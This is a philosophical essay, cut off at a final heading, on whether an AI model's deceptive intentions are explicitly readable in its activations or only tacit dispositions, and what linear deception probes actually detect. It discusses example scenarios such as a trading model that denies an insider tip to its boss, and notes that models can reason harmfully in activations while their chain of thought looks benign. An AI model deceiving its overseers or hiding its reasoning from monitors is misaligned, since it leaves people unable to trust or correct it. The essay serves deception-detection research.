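# Explicit and tacit representation of deceptive intentions in trained neural networks

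## Weights, activations and the question of where an intention could be

Philosophers of mind distinguish two ways a system can have information. A system represents something explicitly when one of its current states has that content and the system uses the state as having that content. For example, a navigation program explicitly represents that a bridge is closed if it stores the entry "bridge closed" and consults the entry when it picks a route. A system represents something tacitly when none of its states has that content, but people ascribe the content to it because of what its design or training makes it do. The distinction grew out of late twentieth-century debates about minds and computer programs. It now has a practical use because several research groups are trying to detect deception by AI systems from the systems' internal states, which requires a state to detect.

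The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported that the designer of a chess program once complained about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, since opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet Dennett observed that nothing with that meaning was tokened anywhere in the program. A state is tokened when it is actually present in the system at a given time, as a written word is present on a page. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) opens with Dennett's story and looks for where such a belief could be in what exists in the system while the program runs.

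A language model that misleads someone raises the same puzzle. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a test scenario in which a model plays a trading bot and receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to trade on. If the model trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information at the time. If it answers no, an observer will naturally describe it as trying to keep the boss from finding out. Like the designer's remark about the queen, this description helps predict what the model will do, such as give an innocent explanation for the trade if the boss presses the point. The question is whether anything in the network, as it produces the "no", represents the aim of making the boss believe there was no tip, or whether the description fits the network only in the way that the designer's remark fitted the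 chess program.

### What strategic deception is

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Plenty of false output is error rather than strategic deception. For example, a model may give a wrong answer about a recent event because its training data end before the event, or it may hallucinate a plausible title for a book that doesn't exist.

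Knowingly saying something false is harder to distinguish from deception. Actors and novelists do it without deceiving anyone, because their audiences expect fiction. Models do something similar. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from an honesty benchmark that cast it as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini assured the President that the documents were safe, and it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a short story would. The benchmark would score the reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, and the narration is decent evidence for their doubt. They raise the same doubt about the trading bot, whose instructions give it an elaborate persona and the name Alpha. The trading case therefore illustrates what strategic deception would look like, but it is not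 a confirmed instance of it.

Smith and colleagues also set aside conditioned deception, which is misleading behaviour that a cue triggers regardless of what the target believes. The remaining behaviour has an aim. A deceptive intention is whatever state or disposition of a system because of which it misleads so that someone will believe something false. This definition deliberately leaves open where the intention is located.

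### How a language model produces a reply

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its smallest part, a unit, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. For example, a unit might have the weights 2 and −1 and a function that turns negative sums into zero. It would output 2 for the inputs 3 and 4, and 0 for the inputs 1 and 4. These outputs are activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input. The weights are the same for both inputs, because training sets them and they do not change in ordinary use. Units are arranged in layers, each of which works on the outputs of the layers below it. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

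The weights correspond roughly to the program in the chess example, and the activations to what exists in the system while the program runs. The comparison is imperfect because the person who wrote the chess program could look through it for a line about queens, but a large model has billions of weights that nobody wrote.

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer. It works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (an engineer's term, and a different use from the philosopher's "tokened"). For each token the network keeps a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

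h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}),

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is the computation that the layer performs. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. Because layers add to the total and do not replace it, what an early layer contributes can persist through many later ones. After the last layer the network turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a step that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes out in full. The software picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the token after that. A reply of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred passes.

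One pass can influence later passes through attention and through the text itself. Attention is the part of each layer that lets it draw on the vectors at all earlier positions, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. Activations that the network computed while processing the tip are thus still available when it answers the boss. However, attention only carries information upwards. Layer 10 at a later position can use what the layers below it computed earlier in the text, but not what layer 30 computed there. A result from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through the text, when the network writes a token and the next pass takes that token in at the bottom.

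This is why written reasoning matters so much in current systems. Many models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. The network outputs this reasoning token by token, as it does the answer, and reads it back as input on later passes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory and argue that in a transformer any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through it at some point.

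If the trading model writes "the boss must not learn about the tip" and then denies having had one, it is fairly clear where to look for the intention, since anyone with access to the written reasoning can read that sentence without special tools. Korbak and colleagues caution, though, that a model can do its harmful reasoning in activations while the written text looks benign, and that some dangerous acts need little reasoning. Denying a tip, for example, takes one word. It is harder to say where the intention is when the written reasoning doesn't mention it, or when there is no written reasoning.

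### Two hypotheses

One possibility is that the intention is a readable state. On this view, during the forward passes that produce the denial, some pattern in the activations represents the aim of making the boss believe there was no tip. The network uses the pattern as an aim, so altering it would alter the denial and any excuses that follow.

The alternative is that the intention is only a disposition in the weights. Training has left the network with a stable tendency to give misleading answers in situations like this one (a policy disposition). The activations still produce every word of the reply, and they may well represent the tip, the question and the company's policy, but they never represent the aim of making the boss believe there was no tip.

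Both hypotheses trace the behaviour back to the weights, since the weights determine which activations a given input produces. They differ on whether those activations include a state that represents the aim before the network gives the misleading answer. Smith and colleagues take the disposition hypothesis seriously. They call it conceivable that a system could be described well in terms of beliefs and goals without having an easily accessible internal representation of them.

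A deceiver like this is conceivable, but it might not be reliable. The chess program's habit was rather stupid, and its opponents learned to exploit it. A reliable deceiver must say different things to a boss who has seen the trading records and to one who has not, keep its story consistent over a long conversation, and tell the truth when that serves it. It is unclear whether weights can produce all of that without any state that represents the aim of the behaviour. The answer affects what an instrument that reads activations would detect in such a system.

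### What a linear probe does

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations from labelled deceptive and honest examples, without changing the network. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, based theirs on a method from earlier work. They took about two hundred short factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and presented each as the model's own words twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and recorded its activations at layer 20. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the finished sentence was true.

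Each example thus supplies an activation vector *h* and a label. Training the probe means finding a list of numbers *w*, as long as *h*, and a single number *b*, such that the score

*w* · *h* + *b*

tends to come out high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. With only three entries, *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), *w* = (1, 0.5, −2) and *b* = 0.2 give 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far *h* lies along it. A standard formula, the logistic function, squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1 (here about 0.67), and the probe flags the example if that number exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Running a probe costs next to nothing, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes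 For Gemini*, point out, because the network computes the activations anyway. Their work informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini, where the target is misuse by users, such as requests for help with cyberattacks, and deception by the model plays no part.

The blue-whale labels record which instruction came before each statement. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the resulting probe as sensitive to deceptive intent. But the model did not choose the statements, there was nobody to mislead, and the instruction was to *pretend*, which the definition of strategic deception is meant to exclude. Other data are needed to show whether a direction found this way has anything to do with an intention to deceive.

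Researchers score probes on examples that the probe did not train on. If a probe of a stated kind predicts a property on new examples better than chance would, the property is decodable from the activations. Three measures come up constantly:

- **Recall** is the share of the deceptive examples that the probe flags at a given threshold.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of the honest examples that it wrongly flags at that threshold.
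- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means coin-tossing.

Any one of these figures can badly mislead without the others. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested several probes on a model that had been asked multiple-choice questions about biological and computer security in a harmful context. The model sometimes picked an answer that contradicted what it had shown it knew. A standard linear probe, reading a layer about two thirds of the way up, had a recall of 0.76 but an AUROC of 0.31, which is worse than chance. Both figures can be true only if the probe also flagged more than half of the honest answers. A simpler probe, which uses the difference between the average deceptive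 and the average honest activation as *w*, had an AUROC of 0.62 at an earlier layer, so deceptive answers tended to score higher than honest ones. Its recall was 0.00, however, because practically none of the deceptive answers cleared the threshold.

A false-positive rate that looks low in a table can also be a problem in use. At a rate of one per cent, a million honest replies produce ten thousand false alarms, so Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic when they set their thresholds.

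If the readable-state hypothesis is correct, there is a definite state for a probe to find, although it might not lie along a single direction and the training examples might not evoke it. If the disposition hypothesis is correct, it is much less clear what a successful probe would be detecting. Training the probe produces a *w* in either case, and that *w* may separate the examples quite well by the topic, the wording of the instruction, or a representation of the statement as false.

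## Dennett and Cummins on information that a system has without representing it

The disposition hypothesis depends on the idea that a system can have information, or an aim, that none of its states represents. Dennett developed this idea in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983), reprinted in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He thought cognitive science paid too much attention to explicit representation, and he distinguished two other styles, implicit and tacit. Cummins agreed that systems have a great deal of information they don't represent, but he denied that having it amounts to believing anything.

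### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, quotes Dennett's definition of explicit representation. The definition requires a physically structured object, such as a formula or a string of symbols, in the functionally relevant place in the system. The object must belong to a set of elements that have an interpretation, as the words of a language do, and the system must have a mechanism for reading it.

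The "bridge closed" entry in a navigation program meets all four conditions. The same words in a programmer's comment would not, because the running program has no mechanism for reading comments. The definition doesn't require the object to look like a sentence, so a pattern of activations could qualify if later layers read it as having a particular content. David Kirsh would add a limit on how much computation the reading takes.

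For Dennett, a system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from what it represents explicitly. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears. The system implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up.

A system implicitly represents whatever follows from the information it stores, whether or not it could ever work it out. A program that stores the axioms of arithmetic, for example, implicitly represents every theorem that follows from them, including theorems whose proofs are too long for any computer. Content that the system could derive with its own resources is "potentially explicit". Chandler doubts that implicit content can explain behaviour unless it is also potentially explicit. In one of Dennett's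 examples, four people have different information about a murder in Trafalgar Square, but each person's information implies the same proposition. All four would react alike if asked whether the proposition was true. Chandler's explanation is that each of them can work it out when asked.

An aim could be implicit in this sense only if the system explicitly represented some broader aim. Suppose the trading model represents that it must do whatever makes the most profit, and also that hiding the tip from the boss makes the most profit. Together, these imply that it must hide the tip. Someone who found only the broader aim would not suspect deception, because that aim looks harmless, but there would still be an explicit aim for an instrument to find. This sense of "implicit" therefore does not cover a system that deceives with no explicit aim at all.

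Dennett introduced tacit representation by asking how a pocket calculator represents the truths of arithmetic. When someone enters 2 + 2, the calculator explicitly represents the question, some interim results and the answer. It has what Dennett, as quoted by Spitzer, calls a "dispositional competence to produce explicit answers to explicit questions", and it does not look up the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 or derive it from stored axioms. Engineers wired the circuits so that the answers would conform to arithmetic. In binary, for instance, the circuit that adds two single digits outputs a 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and carries a 1 to the next column when both are. The voltages in the circuit stand for digits, but none of them stands for a rule of addition.

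Spitzer contrasts this calculator with one that uses a lookup table, whose entries would be explicit representations because the machine consults them. A table for every pair of numbers of up to eight digits would need 10<sup>16</sup> entries, so the circuit is more practical to build. But both machines would give the same answer to every sum, so nobody could tell from the answers alone which one represented sums explicitly. Similarly, nobody can tell from a model's denials alone whether it represents an aim.

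Dennett also allowed that tacit representation can be temporary. His example is a lift that can switch between a program for working days and one for nights and weekends. The position of the switch is a real state that an engineer could read, but it only selects which dispositions are in force and does not state any rule. Similarly, a network might have an activation pattern that puts it into a mode that produces misleading output, without representing the aim of misleading anyone. A probe could detect that pattern, and the probe's users might easily mistake it for the intention to deceive.

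### The regress argument

The main argument that some competence has to be tacit comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked what he called the Intellectualist Legend, the view that intelligent action always requires some prior theoretical operation, such as deliberating or consulting a rule. Tanney (2009), in *Ryle’s Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, sets out his objection in detail. Applied to rules, it runs as follows:

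1. Suppose that a system can use a rule only by consulting a representation of that rule.
2. Consulting a representation is something that a system can do well or badly. It has to find the right rule, recognise that the rule applies and get from the rule to an action. So it needs a further rule for consulting.
3. Given the supposition, it can use the further rule only by consulting a representation of it, for which it needs yet another rule, and so on without end.
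4. No system can finish an endless series of consultations before it acts.
5. But systems do use rules. Calculators add, and people follow recipes.
6. So the supposition is false. A system must be able to use some rules without consulting representations of them.

Step 2 is the most open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* supports it by pointing out that following instructions is itself an achievement, something people often get wrong and master through practice. So anyone who explains a skill by saying that the person follows instructions is explaining it with another skill.

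Lewis Carroll raised the same kind of problem for logic in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The system that stores the two sentences about donkeys still has to get from them to Eeyore's ears. Suppose it also stores the sentence "If Eeyore is a donkey and all donkeys have ears, then Eeyore has ears." It still hasn't drawn the conclusion, and a fourth sentence saying that the conclusion follows from the other three wouldn't help. At some point the system has to make the inference. Steiner (2005) notes in *Mental Explicitness* that even the classical school of cognitive science accepted this. Its best-known defenders, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, held that a mind computes over explicit representations but granted that some of the rules for doing so must be hardwired.

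Fodor thought that computers show how the regress stops, since at the lowest level a built-in causal process takes over, with nothing left to consult. Tanney replies that this misses Ryle's point, because Ryle was asking what makes an action count as intelligent. She concludes that if computers ultimately rely on mere causal processes, they are a poor model of intelligent activity. The question of where an intention could be doesn't require settling this dispute, since both sides accept that a machine can run on rules that nothing in it represents.

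The argument does not show which rules must be tacit, or how many. A computer's processor carries out its basic instructions because of its wiring, but the navigation program running on it still stores "bridge closed" explicitly. A few dozen built-in operations are enough to run a program with millions of stored rules. A language model multiplies and adds without representing how to do so, so some of its competence is certainly tacit, but its activations may still contain an explicit aim of making the boss believe that there was no tip.

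Fodor accepted hardwired rules, but he also held that a belief or desire can cause behaviour only if the system explicitly represents its content. Steiner quotes his slogan, "No intentional causation without explicit representation". Someone who agrees with Fodor can accept every step of the regress argument and still expect to find a deceptive network's intention represented in its activations. To argue that an intention, and not just a rule, is tacit, one has to look at how a system could produce the behaviour without representing the aim.

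### Three kinds of inexplicit information

Cummins calls information inexplicit when a system has it without any symbolic structure that has it as content. He applies this idea to the chess program's early queen moves. Because he allows information to be false, bad advice about moving the queen early can count as information.

He first sets aside a case he finds boring. The chess system, which he names CHESS, might have a rule that in certain circumstances it should construct the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early, when the highest-rated piece is the queen, CHESS will construct the goal of deploying the queen. The program contains no rule about early queen moves, but the running system explicitly represents the goal of deploying the queen.

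Deception could work like this too. A network's weights might give it only a general tendency to protect whatever its current task depends on. During the conversation with the boss, it could then form, in its activations, the aim of hiding this particular tip. If a researcher searched the weights for a rule about deceiving bosses and found none, they would have learned little about whether the network had an intention that could be read from its activations. The harder cases are those in which CHESS never constructs the goal.

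The information may be implicit in the flow of control, meaning the order in which a program carries out its steps. Cummins imagines a system that finds faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. When it reaches the instruction "check the capacitors", it has the information that the power supply is working, because it could not have reached this instruction otherwise. It need not have stored that fact anywhere, and programmers constantly rely on this.

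CHESS could bring its queen out early for a similar reason. Suppose it considers its pieces from the lowest-rated upwards and turns to a higher-rated piece only when no lower-rated one has an acceptable move. This order should delay queen moves. But suppose the programmer also designed the move-scoring routine for the middle and end of the game, and made it reward aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so CHESS keeps rejecting moves by lower-rated pieces and gets to the queen much too soon. In effect, CHESS assumes that only a queen move is acceptable, though it has no goal about queens.

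A customer-service program could mislead people in the same way. Suppose it drafts a full answer, then a partial one, then a flat denial, and sends the first draft that a scoring routine accepts. Its designers put the denial last so that customers would rarely see it, but they tuned the routine on conversations with anxious customers, so it gives reassuring language higher scores. When someone asks whether a heater has a known fault, the full and partial answers score too low, and the program sends "No". It has no representation of what the customer will believe, or of any reason to hide the fault.

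Information of this kind can sometimes still be decoded. A computer keeps track of its current instruction in a small piece of memory, and an engineer who could read only that piece could correctly infer that the power supply was working. A transformer doesn't branch within a forward pass, since it runs the same layers in the same order for every input. But some pattern in its activations might arise only when the processing that favours an honest answer has failed. A probe could use that pattern to predict a misleading answer even if the network didn't represent an aim to mislead.

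Cummins's next kind of information is implicit in the domain, the environment in which a system operates. He imagines writing directions from your house to his using only lefts, rights and counts of intersections and houses. The directions don't include his address, and you couldn't deduce it from them even if you knew where your own house was. If he also gave you directions to his friend Paul's house, you couldn't tell whether he and Paul lived in the same place without following both sets, on the ground or on a detailed map. His address therefore isn't implicit in Dennett's sense, because no premises in the directions imply it. But the directions still carry information about where he lives, since you could fairly complain that he had given you the wrong information if they led you to the bus depot.

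In a chess version, Cummins supposes that CHESS has rather poor tactics for taking control of the centre. Good opponents exploit these tactics to create positions in which only the queen can protect the knights. The queen therefore keeps coming out early, although nothing in CHESS represents the goal of bringing it out. Cummins remarks that if anyone has that goal, it is the opponent.

A model's answers can also mislead because of someone else's goal. For example, a model might answer questions about an investment fund truthfully and briefly. The fund lost a third of its value four years ago and has grown ever since. Its marketing staff choose which questions appear on the website, and they include "Has the fund lost money in the past three years?" The model answers "No", and many readers conclude that the fund has never had a bad year. Only the marketing staff intend this. The same model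 would inform readers well if the staff chose different questions. Even a perfect instrument for reading the model's activations would not find an aim to mislead.

In the remaining case, the system executes a rule that it does not represent. Cummins compares two ways of finding out why an appliance won't start. A novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and infers from this belief that it would be a good idea to check the plug. An expert simply follows the rule "If the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in." The expert is faster and makes different kinds of mistakes.

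An artificial expert could have this rule in two ways. It could store the rule in memory, where it can consult it, in which case it represents the rule. Or the rule could be an instruction in its program, in which case the system checks plugs when appliances don't start but doesn't represent the rule. CHESS might have the instruction "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen" in this second way. It would have to represent the state of the game, including the fact that it was early, but not the instruction.

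The trading model's equivalent would be a disposition to deny the tip whenever someone asks about it. This would be conditioned deception, since it does not depend on what the person believes. Under a more complicated rule, the model might deny the tip to people who have not seen the trading records and admit it to people who have. It would then have to represent what the person has seen, just as CHESS has to represent that the game has only just begun, but it would still not have to represent the aim of producing a false belief.

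Of the three kinds, this one is closest to the disposition hypothesis, though nobody would have written the rule. Training would have to produce weights with the same effect as a written rule, and the rule might not correspond to any separable part of those weights.

### Executing a rule and believing it

Cummins agrees with Dennett that it is useful to describe the chess program as thinking it should get its queen out early. He also thinks the description can pick out something real in the system, namely whatever physical facts enable it to execute the program. But he denies that CHESS believes anything about when to move the queen. In his view, a system knows or believes something only if it has a representation that is available as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment against evidence.

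CHESS's representations of the board can meet these conditions. It can reason from the fact that a knight is under attack, and it updates the position when the opponent moves. It can neither reason from the queen instruction nor update it. If CHESS loses fifty games in a row because of early queen moves, it won't count the losses against the instruction, and somebody will have to rewrite the program. CHESS brings the queen out early without sharing the programmer's belief that it should. Cummins says that a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch" in the same sense, and nobody supposes that the rubber band believes the rule.

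A common reply is that CHESS has procedural knowledge, or knows *how* to deploy its queen. Cummins grants that people talk this way about minds and computers, though not about rubber bands. He thinks "procedural knowledge" properly applies to the system that stores its rule about plugs in memory and can consult it. But he maintains that executing a rule is not enough for a system to know it.

Cummins also argues that CHESS doesn't represent its instructions even though the computer's disk contains a copy of the program. A different system reads that copy, namely the interpreter, which is the software that runs CHESS. The instructions are therefore represented to the interpreter and not to CHESS. The same reasoning applies to neural networks. A computer stores a network's weights as numbers in memory and reads them to calculate the activations, but this doesn't make the weights representations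 *to* the network, so someone who finds the weights in memory hasn't thereby found an explicit intention.

Training complicates the comparison with chess. A training algorithm changes the weights when the outputs score badly, which looks a little like correcting a belief in response to evidence. However, the algorithm makes these changes from outside, as the programmer does for CHESS. During an ordinary conversation the weights stay fixed, and the network can't examine the dispositions they give it the way it can examine a sentence in its chain of thought.

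A bigger difficulty in applying Cummins's argument to deception is that his conditions are for belief. An intention doesn't have to stand up to evidence in the same way. We would instead expect it to combine with beliefs to produce new ways of achieving its end. A model that represents the aim of hiding the tip, and then learns that the boss has ordered a search of its messages, has what it needs to work out that the messages are a problem. A model that only executes the rule "deny the tip when asked" has no response to the search. This contrast becomes less clear as the executed rules get more elaborate, so Cummins has not shown that a disposition could never be an intention.

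Chandler thinks the queen case is better described as a desire than as a belief. He proposes that a system tacitly desires an outcome if the function of its behaviour is to bring about that outcome and no internal state has the function of prompting the behaviour. For example, some fungi strangle roundworms that brush against them. It is natural to say that the fungus wants to eat the worm, though it contains nothing like a representation of a meal.

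This account fits Cummins's chess example badly, though it may well be reasonable for the fungus. Chandler says that early queen deployment is a function of the program's behaviour. But in the version he cites, where CHESS considers its lower-rated pieces first, the design was supposed to keep the queen back, and the early moves were a side effect. By Chandler's definition, then, the program has no tacit desire to bring the queen out. The distinction between a function and a side effect also matters for any model that misleads people. Training may have favoured the model because it caused false beliefs, or the false beliefs may have been a by-product of something else that training rewarded.

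### How clear the idea of tacit representation is

Dennett conceded that he had given the word "tacit" only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning one that relies on examples. Chandler complains that the examples are of several sorts and that Dennett doesn't systematically explain what unites them. More seriously, he complains that Dennett doesn't say what attitude a system has towards the things it tacitly represents. A calculator that tacitly represents arithmetic might know the rules, believe them or merely conform to them. This omission matters a lot when the content is an aim, because a system can conform to a pattern without aiming at anything.

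It is also unclear whether tacit representation requires something that does the representing. Spitzer thinks it does, and that in a calculator the circuitry is the representation, because it carries information about how to do arithmetic and has the function of carrying it. She takes these two requirements from the philosopher Fred Dretske, and uses "information" in an everyday sense that she admits is vague. She also accepts that a female cricket's body tacitly represents how to find a mate, because the cricket's hearing apparatus passes on the song of her own species and steers her towards it without any map of her surroundings. Cummins would say that a system that merely executes a rule does not represent it, except in the degenerate sense in which the rubber band does.

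The appeal to function at least keeps tacit representation from applying to everything. Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but Chandler points out that their orbits don't serve any function, so there is no reason to say that planets tacitly represent the laws. On either Spitzer's or Cummins's view, we should expect the calculator to contain machinery that produces the right answers, but no state that it reads as a rule of arithmetic.

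The categories in the table below overlap. Many of the rules that Cummins describes as executed but not represented would count as tacit in Dennett's sense.

| Category | Example of a content | What someone would have to find inside the system |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit (Dennett) | The bridge is closed | A state with this content, in a place where the system reads it and uses it as having this content |
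| Implicit (Dennett) | Eeyore has ears | Explicit states that together logically imply the content |
| Tacit (Dennett) | How to add | A structure that gives the system the matching disposition because of how people built or trained it, with no state that has the content and no explicit states that imply it |
| Control-implicit (Cummins) | The power supply is working | An order of steps that lets the system reach its present step only if the content is true, or only if the system has in effect assumed it, with no state that has the content |
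| Domain-implicit (Cummins) | Where the house is | Steps that lead to the right result only in a particular environment, so that the inside of the system is not enough to determine the content |
| Executed but not represented (Cummins) | Deploy the queen early | Machinery that carries out the rule whenever its condition holds, with no representation of the rule that the system can reason from or revise |

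## Kirsh's measure of explicitness and what a probe can decode

Dennett's definition of explicit representation requires a mechanism for reading the state, but it doesn't limit how much computation the reading can take. A state that took a billion steps to interpret could count as explicit, just as the entry "bridge closed" does. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) that explicitness depends on how much computation is needed. His proposal applies directly to linear probes, because they also read states and can do only a small, fixed amount of computation.

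### Explicitness as cost

Kirsh describes computation as making implicit information explicit. Someone who works out the cube root of 125 starts with a description that isn't explicitly about 5 and ends with one that is. He proposes that the less computation a given creature needs to extract a piece of information from a representation, the more explicitly the representation encodes it. The numeral "5" thus encodes the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, and "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" encodes it less explicitly still.

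The effort needed to retrieve information depends on the reader as well as on the representation. Someone who has memorised the powers of 5 up to the seventeenth can retrieve the answer at once, so for them even the longest expression is nearly as explicit as the numeral. Similarly, practised wine tasters immediately recognise flavours that a novice would struggle to pick out. On Kirsh's account, then, a representation is explicit or implicit only for a particular reader.

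Kirsh also suggested that a symbol encodes something explicitly only if its reader can extract it in constant time, meaning that the number of steps doesn't grow with the size of the input. For example, you can tell whether a decimal number is even by looking at its last digit, however long the number is. To tell whether it is divisible by three, you have to add up all the digits, which takes longer for longer numbers. By this criterion, decimal notation makes evenness explicit and divisibility by three implicit. Base three does the reverse, because there the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by three, but you need all the digits to tell whether it is even.

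Kirsh therefore differs from Dennett on remote consequences, such as theorems of arithmetic with impossibly long proofs. Kirsh holds that if some information is prohibitively hard to recover, the system need not represent it at all, even implicitly.

### Form and place, or ease of use

Kirsh argued against the structural view that explicitness depends on a representation's form and its place in the system. Steiner attributes this view to Fodor and Pylyshyn. For Pylyshyn, a system explicitly encodes rules if its physical states map onto the rules as written in a standard notation. Fodor required a state to represent its content through its own syntactic features, much as a sentence does through the arrangement of its words. Neither definition includes how easily the system can access the content.

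Kirsh thought that the structural view borrows too much from written language. Words on a page have a definite location and meaning, they keep that meaning in other sentences, and a reader who knows the language grasps it immediately. But an expression can have some of these features without the others. "The fifth root of 3125" has a definite location and meaning, yet most readers can't immediately say which number it is. Kirsh concluded that our intuitions about explicitness are confused and even inconsistent, and he gave priority to availability.

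Robert Hadley replied in 1995 that Kirsh had not shown our usage to be seriously confused or inconsistent. The root example gives Hadley some support, since we can say without contradiction that the expression explicitly mentions 3125 and implicitly picks out 5. Hadley also objected that the constant-time criterion is far too strict, because it would prevent almost every sentence of natural language from being an explicit representation. Readers usually need more time for longer sentences, and even a short one can be hard. Kirsh's own example is "Police police police police police", which means that police who are policed by other police also police police. Hadley's objection is a good reason to drop the fixed cut-off, but explicitness could still come in degrees, with easy sentences near the explicit end.

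Martínez and Ezquerro (1998) defended an intermediate view in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*. Their three conditions for explicit information together preserve a structural requirement and treat explicitness as continuous. They supported these conditions with psychological research, including Annette Karmiloff-Smith's work on how children's knowledge develops, and used the conditions to examine whether neural networks can have explicit rules.

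Some structural requirement does seem necessary because, as Steiner points out, a view based on ease of use alone blurs the difference between information a system could access at a given moment and information it is accessing. On such a view, knowledge in a network's weights can count as explicit because the network can easily use it. Steiner finds this consequence in the work of the philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin, though he reads Kirsh as still requiring a distinct physical state. Accepting this consequence would undermine the contrast between the two hypotheses about deception, since a mere disposition to mislead could then count as an explicit intention.

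Clapin (1999), in *What, exactly, is explicitness?*, argued that nobody can determine which representations are explicit without appealing to the processes that operate on them. He was objecting to the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, whose theory of consciousness relied on treating activations as explicit and weights as not. His objection seems right. A network computes a great many activations, and a number doesn't have any particular content just because it is an activation.

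By Steiner's own definition, a system explicitly represents a content at a given time if it contains a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content. The structure can extend over many units, and each unit can help to carry other contents, but two contents can't share exactly the same set of active units. Read strictly, this restriction is too strong for neural networks. Suppose that one unit holds the sum of two numbers, *p* + *q*, and another holds their difference, *p* − *q*. One later unit can recover *p* as half the sum of the two activations, and another can recover *q* as half their difference. The network can read the two numbers separately, although they occupy the same units, because they lie along different directions in activation space.

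### A linear probe as a reader with a budget

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries in an activation vector. For a vector with 3,000 entries, this takes 3,000 multiplications whatever the text is about, so the probe works in constant time. Units in the network's later layers also begin with a weighted sum, so if a linear probe can extract some information, the network could also extract it with little computation, though it may not do so.

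Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure of information that takes the reader's limits into account. They give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In standard information theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. A reader who can't break the code learns practically nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction rules that the reader can use:

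I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

X is what the reader sees, such as a vector of activations, and Y is what the reader has to predict, such as whether a reply is deceptive. Both terms on the right measure average surprise. A rule assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its surprise, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct one. A probability of 1/2 gives one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, and certainty gives zero. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve without using X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest when the rule can use X.

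The difference between them is called V-information, or usable information. Suppose that half of a model's replies are deceptive. Without the activations, the lowest average surprise any rule can achieve is one bit. If the best linear rule using the activations lowers this to 0.3 bits, the activations contain 0.7 bits of linearly usable information about deception. When V includes every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

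V-information makes Kirsh's point about the reader precise. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a representation that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form may contain a lot of information about it, but little that is usable. The paper also describes a conditional version, which measures how much usable information a representation adds to what another variable already provides. This version suits deception well, because a researcher could use whether the reply is false as the other variable and measure what the activations add. If they add nothing that a linear rule can use, a linear probe's success on those data is not evidence that it has found an intention.

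V-information is an average, so it can be high even when a probe does badly on some examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single examples, which can be negative. Suppose again that half the replies are deceptive, and that a probe gives one of the deceptive replies a probability of only 0.1 of being deceptive. The surprise is about 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a rule that ignores the activations, so the value for that reply is about −2.3 bits.

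Processing X can't increase Shannon information about Y, a result known as the data processing inequality, but it can increase usable information about Y. Decrypting a message, for example, adds nothing to its total information, but lets a reader who couldn't break the code use what was there. The layers of a neural network can likewise make information more usable without adding to the total.

### A property that no linear rule can read

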